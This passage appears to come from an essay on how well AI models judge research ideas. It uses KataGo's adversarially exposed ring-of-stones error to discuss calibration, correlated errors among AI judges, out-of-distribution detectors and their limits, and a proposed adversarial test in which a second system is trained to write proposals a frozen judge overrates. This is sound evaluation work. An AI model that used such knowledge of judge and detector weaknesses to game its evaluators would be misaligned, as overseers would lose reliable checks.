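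Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, compared ideas by measured performance rather than by citations or journal tiers, which record what other researchers thought. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas, mostly about language processing, from public tables that rank methods on standard tests (benchmarks), and asked which idea in each pair had scored higher. Again, an answer counted only if it was right with the ideas shown in both orders. After training, a small model with eight billion parameters was right on 77.1% of the pairs in the main test, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

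Mule and colleagues then tested the same model on ideas from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, all from papers published in 2024 or later. Its accuracy fell to 45.7%. Part of the drop came from a harder test, which included pairs with almost equal scores that the main test had left out. The accuracy of GPT-5, which had no special training for either test, also fell, to 46.0%. The trained model had led GPT-5 by 16 points on familiar ideas, but this lead disappeared on the unfamiliar ones.

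Some of what it had learned did carry over. On another team's collection of ideas from various areas, a version trained to reason before answering scored 67.5%, compared with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 with a literature search. The reasoning version was also the best of the trained models on the later ideas from other areas, at 49.1%. But it often justified its choices superficially, for example by calling one idea more recent when the descriptions contained no dates. Preferring newer ideas is a useful rule on benchmarks that keep improving, but it can't distinguish a good new idea from a bad one.

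### Proposals that nobody has tried

Authors and usually reviewers have already screened published ideas, but a laboratory deciding what to do next has to judge proposals without that screening. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested this kind of judgment on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions drawn mostly from real research projects. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussing disagreements in pairs.

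The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Scores from colleagues who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher matched the preference 77% of the time, which serves as the estimate of human accuracy.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. Random guessing on the test's 92 pairs would average 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points, so about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. Every other model scored within that range.

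Baig and colleagues did not select unusual proposals, so these scores should not be blamed on novelty. They found that the models made errors by giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although the models had been told not to focus on this. On 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

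Before the discussions, the researchers themselves agreed with one another only 53% of the time on pairs that weren't selected for confidence. The 77% figure applies to pairs chosen because the answer seemed clear. A model that disagrees with the researchers may have poor judgment or may give weight to different qualities, and only carrying out the proposals could show which.

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper and two possible next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. The models saw each of 80 pairs in both orders and chose the recommended step both times for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs, depending on the model. In a small pilot, people chose it 61.1% of the time, though they saw each pair in only one order.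 Trehan and Chopra treat the recommended step as a reference point, not the correct answer, because another direction might have been just as good.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read seven papers on language processing that had appeared only weeks earlier. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. It named a possible result for each experiment, estimated its probability, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they seemed. A separate AI agent then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank.

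The forecasts can be graded objectively because the named result either occurred or did not. Kanke used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster that always states the success rate seen on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the short descriptions of the experiments, did about as well, so the research that went into designing an experiment had not measurably improved the model's forecast of its result.

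The rankings were less impressive. Three AI auditors judged which of the five experiments had been the most valuable. The proposing model had ranked that experiment first 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. However, picking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well, and models tended to write down the obvious experiments first.

In Kanke, AI judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. They rated 73 of those as adventurous, meaning both non-obvious and going beyond the original paper. Adventurous experiments were rated sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest. But when models ranked experiments in a fresh session, without having seen how the experiments came about, they put an adventurous one first less often than random ranking would have.

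That is some of the most direct evidence that AI judges undervalue ideas because they are unusual. But the judges may have reasonably preferred experiments that were likely to work, since the results named for these experiments occurred less often. All the ratings came from AI models, and two of the three auditors were also among the models under test. The experiments were small, with at most 45 minutes of computing time each. Only 5% of them opened a direction that the original paper merely suggested.

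### Bad ideas or distrust of the unfamiliar?

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI research proposals with what researchers did next. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They checked how closely the proposals resembled papers that appeared between January and August 2026. On average, the proposals were only 18% as similar to the 2026 papers as those papers were to one another. The agents often found the same problems as researchers but rarely the same solutions.

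A proposal that matches no paper might be a bad idea, or a good one that nobody has pursued yet. Eleven reviewers therefore rated 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which were which. Half of the proposals matched a paper, and half of the papers matched a proposal. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Documents | Overall | Feasibility | Expected success |
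|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that match a proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Proposals that match a paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Papers without a match | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals without a match | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

The unmatched proposals did worst on all three measures, though their overall rating was only 1.3 points below that of the matched ones. Their expected success was 7.6 points lower. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

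This may be right, but the ratings can't establish it. Expected success is the reviewers' forecast, and nobody carried out the proposals to check it. Reviewers who distrusted unfamiliar approaches would have given similar ratings even if the approaches were good. Boudreau and colleagues' grant competition gives some reason to suspect such distrust. With only 48 proposals in each group, chance may also account for part of the difference.

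Reviewers took 86% of the proposals in each group for AI work, so prejudice against AI writing doesn't explain why the unmatched proposals did worse than the matched ones, though it could have lowered the ratings of both. The unmatched papers were rated about as well as the matched papers, but this doesn't show that reviewers had nothing against unfamiliar ideas. The unmatched papers were those whose ideas the AI agents had failed to propose, and human reviewers may have found those ideas familiar.

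Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout produced proposals that matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals matched far fewer, yet their rating of 46.9 was close to the papers' average of 49.5. Resemblance to later papers is therefore a poor measure of quality, and a lack of resemblance is weak evidence against an idea. Carrying out a random sample of matched and unmatched proposals would be a much better test of their quality.

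### New results in mathematics

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence that AI systems can get beyond familiar ideas, because a correct proof settles whether an idea worked, unlike a citation count or a reviewer's rating. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and helped solve long-open problems.

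These successes don't show how accurately a system first judges which approach will work. It can try many bad ideas, since checking will expose the ones that fail, and published successes don't show how many attempts failed. Mathematicians had also posed these problems long before, so solving them doesn't test a system's judgment of which questions are worth asking.

Even so, a system could hardly help solve such problems by trying steps at random. Its judgment of which steps were promising must have been good enough to be useful on problems people had not yet solved. The argument from Go is therefore much stronger where nothing like a proof can correct the system's judgment, and it does not imply that systems will fail whenever an idea is new.

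### Which studies test novelty?

A proper test of judgment on novel directions needs ideas of a kind the judge has not learned from, and a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the idea. The table compares the eight studies on both points.

| Study | What counts as right | How new the ideas are |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Score on hidden test data | Known methods, sometimes combined or modified |
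| Tong and colleagues | Citations | Later papers and other fields |
| Gong and colleagues | Tier of the journal | Later articles and other fields |
| Mule and colleagues | Score on a benchmark | Later ideas from other fields |
| Baig and colleagues | A confident researcher's preference | Untried proposals, not sorted by novelty |
| Trehan and Chopra | The authors' recommended next step | Untried directions, not sorted by novelty |
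| Kanke | Whether a named result occurred, and AI ratings of value | Obvious and non-obvious experiments, labelled separately |
| Zhong and colleagues | Resemblance to later papers, and reviewers' ratings | Proposals with and without a human counterpart |

Kanke comes closest, because the study identifies non-obvious ideas and tests them. But AI auditors still judge whether an experiment was worth doing, and a small experiment can't show where a whole direction would lead. Mule and colleagues have a more objective answer. They found that a trained judge lost its lead on later ideas from other fields, which fits the prediction from Go, though those ideas were unfamiliar to the judge and not necessarily new to science. Zhong and colleagues single out proposals that researchers had not pursued, but have only forecasts of how those proposals would turn out.

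The other five studies test novelty only in a weaker sense or not at all. Testing a judge on papers from a later date or a different field can reveal that it has learned habits specific to one period or field, as it did in Gong and colleagues' study, but most papers in any year and any field follow established lines. No study in the table tracks an unprecedented research direction long enough to show whether it succeeded.

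## How could a blind spot in research judgment be noticed in time?

A blind spot in research judgment is probably best found by deliberately attacking the judge and trying some of the ideas it rejects. In Go, a deliberate attack showed how serious the ring error was. KataGo's stated confidence did not reveal the error, other programs made the same one, and KataGo's estimate of its own error apparently did little to protect against it.

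### Stated confidence

A judge is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Of all the proposals to which it gives a 90% chance of success, for example, 90% should succeed. Calibration describes a whole collection of forecasts, so a judge can be well calibrated on average and badly wrong about a small class. In this invented example, the judge gives every proposal a 90% chance:

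| Proposals | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 980 | 898 | 91.6% |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The judge's predictions are perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 proposals, even though it predicted 18 successes among the 20 unfamiliar ones and only two succeeded. Checking those 20 separately would reveal the error, but someone must first think of grouping them together.

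An ordinary calibration check would not have exposed the ring error either. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in less than 0.1% of games, so a sample of 10,000 games would contain fewer than ten. Suppose there were ten, and KataGo lost them all. If it had estimated a 99% chance of winning at some point in every game in the sample, those losses would lower its win rate from 99.0% to 98.9%, and random variation alone typically moves the rate by that much.

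A research judge needs separate checks for many possible classes, such as fields, methods and degrees of distance from earlier work, because pooling them can hide errors in both directions. In Kanke's experiment, four of the six models overestimated probabilities on average, and the other two underestimated them.

Asking the judge the same question several times may not reveal a blind spot about unfamiliar proposals. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested a small language model that picks out names in financial text, and measured its confidence by how much its repeated answers agreed. On news and tweets, which were unfamiliar to the model, the answers with the highest agreement were no longer the most reliable.

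### Second opinions

A player who doubted KataGo's evaluation of a ring of stones could have checked it with Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo or MiniGo, but all three would probably have made the same mistake. Separate teams had trained these programs, but by similar methods. Agreement between similar systems is weak evidence because they may be wrong about the same things.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two language models accept the same false claim:

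P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, which would raise that to 4.2%. The correlation between models of different families was 0.26, which gives 3.3%. Choosing the second model from another family would help a little, but both models would still accept the same false claim over three times as often as if their errors were independent.

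The measured benefit was also small. Across 15 models, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they shared a family and 8.9% when they didn't. These figures come from reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. With a second way of reading the activations, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

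More accurate models are not necessarily more independent judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading others underrates those more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answer is wrong. An AI judge could similarly underrate a research idea that improves on its own understanding.

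Adding more judges soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

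The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation (φ) of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Newer models have since replaced those in the panel, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect greater accuracy to make their errors more independent.

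When several models judge research, a dissenting judgment may be more informative than the majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote discards that answer when only a few models give it. A laboratory could instead treat disagreement as a reason to run a small experiment. This works better if the models have learned from different evidence, for example one from reviewers' scores and another from experimental results.

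Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check misses the error if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. It would also miss the ring error, since KataGo consistently rates one player as winning and the other as losing.

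A different consistency check does expose the ring error. In many positions, KataGo's misjudgment disappeared when Wu edited the board to break the ring but kept the other important features. A laboratory could similarly replace a fashionable method's name in a proposal with a plain description and see whether the score changes. But it is hard to guess which change to try. Wu described the ring test only after the adversary had revealed the weakness.

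### KataGo's estimate of its own error

KataGo's network predicts how inaccurate its own evaluation is likely to be. KataGo's documentation explains that training compares the network's short-term estimate at turn t, v(t), with a weighted average of the search's values V over the following turns:

A(t) = 1/6 × [V(t) + 5/6 × V(t+1) + (5/6)² × V(t+2) + ...]

training target for the predicted error = (v(t) − A(t))²

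The search then counts an evaluation with a low predicted error as more than one visit and one with a high predicted error as a fraction of a visit, both in the average values and in the PUCT formula. The predicted error is low in calm positions, rises when a fight breaks out and falls again when the fight is settled. Together with another change to the search, this method made KataGo about 75 Elo points stronger.

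The method is weak because the network learns to predict disagreement with its own later search, which may still be wrong. Suppose the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning, and the search agrees for 30 turns, then finds that the opponent can capture a ring and lowers its estimate to zero. The turns after the drop together carry only (5/6)³⁰, or 0.4%, of the weight, so the training target is about 0.00002. Three turns before the drop, it is 0.33. The predicted error could therefore warn of the capture only shortly before the search finds it, which may be too late to save the ring. Since self-play rarely includes such captures, the network has little chance to learn to give even this late warning. The method appeared in KataGo in June 2021, a year before the network that the original adversary beat, so it apparently gave little protection against ring captures.

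A research judge could similarly learn to predict how much its assessment of a proposal will change after further reading. This would identify assessments that are likely to change, but it would miss any error the judge repeats after reading more.

Learning from actual outcomes is safer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a simple probe to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, using the model's activations after it had read the question but before it answered. The probe was trained on trivia questions, but it also worked on several other sets of knowledge questions and was more accurate than the models' stated confidence. These questions all had known answers. To train such a probe for a research judge, a laboratory would need many proposals with known outcomes, including ones the judge had rejected.

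### Detecting unfamiliar proposals

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs unlike those a model was trained on. *AP-OOD* (2026), which improves such detection for summarisation and translation, gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe. If the recipe is detected as unfamiliar, the summariser could decline to answer instead of making a confident mistake. Similarly, a model that judges research could pass unfamiliar proposals to people.

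In Go, novelty alone is a poor warning sign, because KataGo judges most new positions well. A useful detector would have to recognise the kind of novelty that causes errors, and training may not push a network to learn that distinction. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. They then tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring their distance from the training images in the network's internal features.

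Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen target above a randomly chosen non-target, so guessing scores 0.5. The score for dogs was 0.537. The network's training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, so it represented the two in much the same way. A model that judges research could likewise mistake a new kind of proposal for an ordinary example of a familiar kind. Li, Lu and colleagues found that larger models and more training data did not remove the problem. Their evidence comes mostly from images, though, and language models learn from far more varied material.

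Some results for language models are better. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts these methods to look for false statements in a model's answers. It reports strong accuracy on reasoning tasks, using a single answer and no extra training.

Other detectors become much less reliable when the material changes. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accept. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tested probes that predict correctness in programming tasks. The table gives AUROC scores for these detectors and for one from the study of financial text, which used a second model's own confidence.

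| Study | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.66 on other datasets |
| *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* | 0.76 | 0.67 in another programming language |
| *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* | 0.92 | 0.63 on news, 0.62 on tweets |

In the programming study, changing the benchmark weakened every method more than changing the language did. One explanation, from *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), is that trained detectors learn which kinds of question are easy, and what they learn doesn't carry over to other questions. A simpler signal, the average probability the model gave to the words of its own answer, did at least as well as the detectors on familiar questions and much better on unfamiliar ones.

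Looking inside the model may also be less useful for catching errors than it seems. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) found that adding the model's internal activations to all the signals available from its output raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

A detector with a score of 0.65 ranks a wrong judgment above a right one about two times in three. This is good enough to help a laboratory decide which proposals to examine first, but not to show that the others are safe. None of these studies tested judgments of research proposals.

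### Deliberate attack

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings of stones before their adversary did. Wu had already seen similar programs struggle with rings, but only the adversary showed how serious the weakness was.

Simpler tests would probably not have shown this. Wang and colleagues also wrote several attacks by hand, and none worked well against the patched KataGo. They cite another team whose similar trained attack won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero that searched with 800 visits per move.

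An equivalent test for a judge of research proposals could work as follows:

1. Researchers freeze the judge, so that it cannot change during the test.
2. They train a second AI system to write proposals that the judge overrates.
3. A third system carries out the proposals without seeing their scores.
4. The second system's reward is the judge's predicted chance of success minus the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
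5. People look for what the most overrated proposals have in common, then write new examples by hand to test whether they have found a real blind spot.

If the judge gives a proposal a 95% chance of success, the reward is 0.95 when the proposal fails and −0.05 when it succeeds. Reversing the sign of the reward would train the system to find good ideas that the judge underrates.

Testing for blind spots is much harder in research than in Go, where scoring a game by the rules takes little computation. It may still be affordable for small computing experiments. In Kanke's study, a model working alone cost an average of $15.31 for five experiments, including proposing them and running them twice. At about $3 each, 10,000 experiments would cost roughly $31,000. No comparable test exists for a research direction whose value takes years to become clear. Researchers could instead use old proposals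 with known outcomes, but a language model's training data may already include those outcomes.

The attacking system might also win through persuasive wording rather than by finding ideas that the judge misunderstands. The result would resemble the passing attack on KataGo, which exposed a real error with little practical importance. Rewriting every proposal in the same plain format before the judge sees it would reduce this risk. Even if the attack fails, the judge may still have blind spots, since some of the adversaries in Go failed only because they got stuck in training.

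### Trying ideas that the judge rejects

If a laboratory runs only the ideas its judge ranks highly, its records will show which ideas the judge overrated but not which ones it wrongly rejected. More records of the same kind will not fix this, and a new judge trained on them will have no evidence against the old judge's rejections.

Go programs have a similar problem, because self-play teaches them little about moves that their search never tries. KataGo therefore adds noise to the policy probabilities at the start of each search during self-play. In effect, it picks about ten legal moves at random and gives each a probability of roughly 2.5%. It directs half of this noise towards moves that the network rates as unlikely but better than most. KataGo's documentation shows a correct move to which an older network gave a probability of only 0.008%, which was still higher than that of almost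 every other neglected move. If the noise picks such a move, its probability rises about 300-fold.

KataGo's developers have not confirmed in controlled tests that directing the noise helps, and the noise did not correct the ring error. Capturing a ring takes many moves, so one random move is not enough, and the value network that makes the error also evaluates whether the attempt looks promising. In research, the result of an experiment comes from outside the model whose judgment is being tested, so random trials should be more informative than random moves are in Go.

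Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 of 10,000 proposed experiments and rejects the other 9,000, giving each a 5% chance of success. That estimate is correct for 8,100 of them, but the remaining 900 are of an unfamiliar kind and would succeed 30% of the time. The laboratory runs all the accepted experiments and a random 2% of the rejected ones.

1. The random sample contains 180 experiments, of which about 162 are familiar and 18 unfamiliar.
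2. About eight of the familiar experiments and five of the unfamiliar ones succeed.
3. The judge predicted nine successes in total and the laboratory sees 13. Chance typically moves this total by about three, so the difference is not a clear warning.
4. Among the 18 unfamiliar experiments, the judge predicted about one success. If it were right, five or more would occur only about once in 600 such samples.
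5. Each experiment in the sample represents 50 rejected ones, so five successes suggest that the judge has rejected about 250 good unfamiliar experiments. The true number is 270.

The trials add 18% to the number of experiments and cost about $550 at $3 each. If the budget is fixed, they must replace 180 accepted experiments. If those would have succeeded 30% of the time, the laboratory loses 54 successes and gains 13 from the trials, a net loss of about 41. In return, it learns that the 882 unfamiliar experiments it hasn't tried are as promising as the ones it accepted, and that running them would produce about 265 successes.

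A uniform sample works poorly for a very small class. If only 90 of the 9,000 experiments were unfamiliar, a uniform sample of 180 would include about two of them. The laboratory could instead split its trials, as KataGo splits its noise, and take 90 from all the rejected experiments and 90 from the 450 that look most unusual. If all the unfamiliar experiments are among those 450, the second group of trials would include about 18 of them, so even a weak detector of unfamiliar proposals is useful. Every rejected experiment should keep some known chance of selection so the laboratory can estimate how many good ones it is missing.

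Kanke's study attempted every proposed experiment, including those ranked last, and shows how to make the comparison fair. The models committed to their forecasts and rankings before any experiment ran. The agent that carried out an experiment did not know its rank, its forecast or which model had proposed it, and every experiment had the same time limit. This prevented low-ranked ideas from failing because an agent put less effort into them.

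The result the model named in advance occurred for 47% of the experiments ranked first and 29% of those ranked last, so the rankings contained some information about what would happen. But AI reviewers rated the first choices as sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick. Running only the first choices could not have revealed this. Kanke notes that some other research systems run only their best-supported ideas in full, so they never fully test their expectations about the rest.

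The models knew that every experiment would run, so they might rank experiments more carefully if their rankings decided which ones to try. The experiments were also very short, and a good direction may need years of work before it succeeds. A failed short trial would wrongly seem to confirm the judge's rejection of such a direction.
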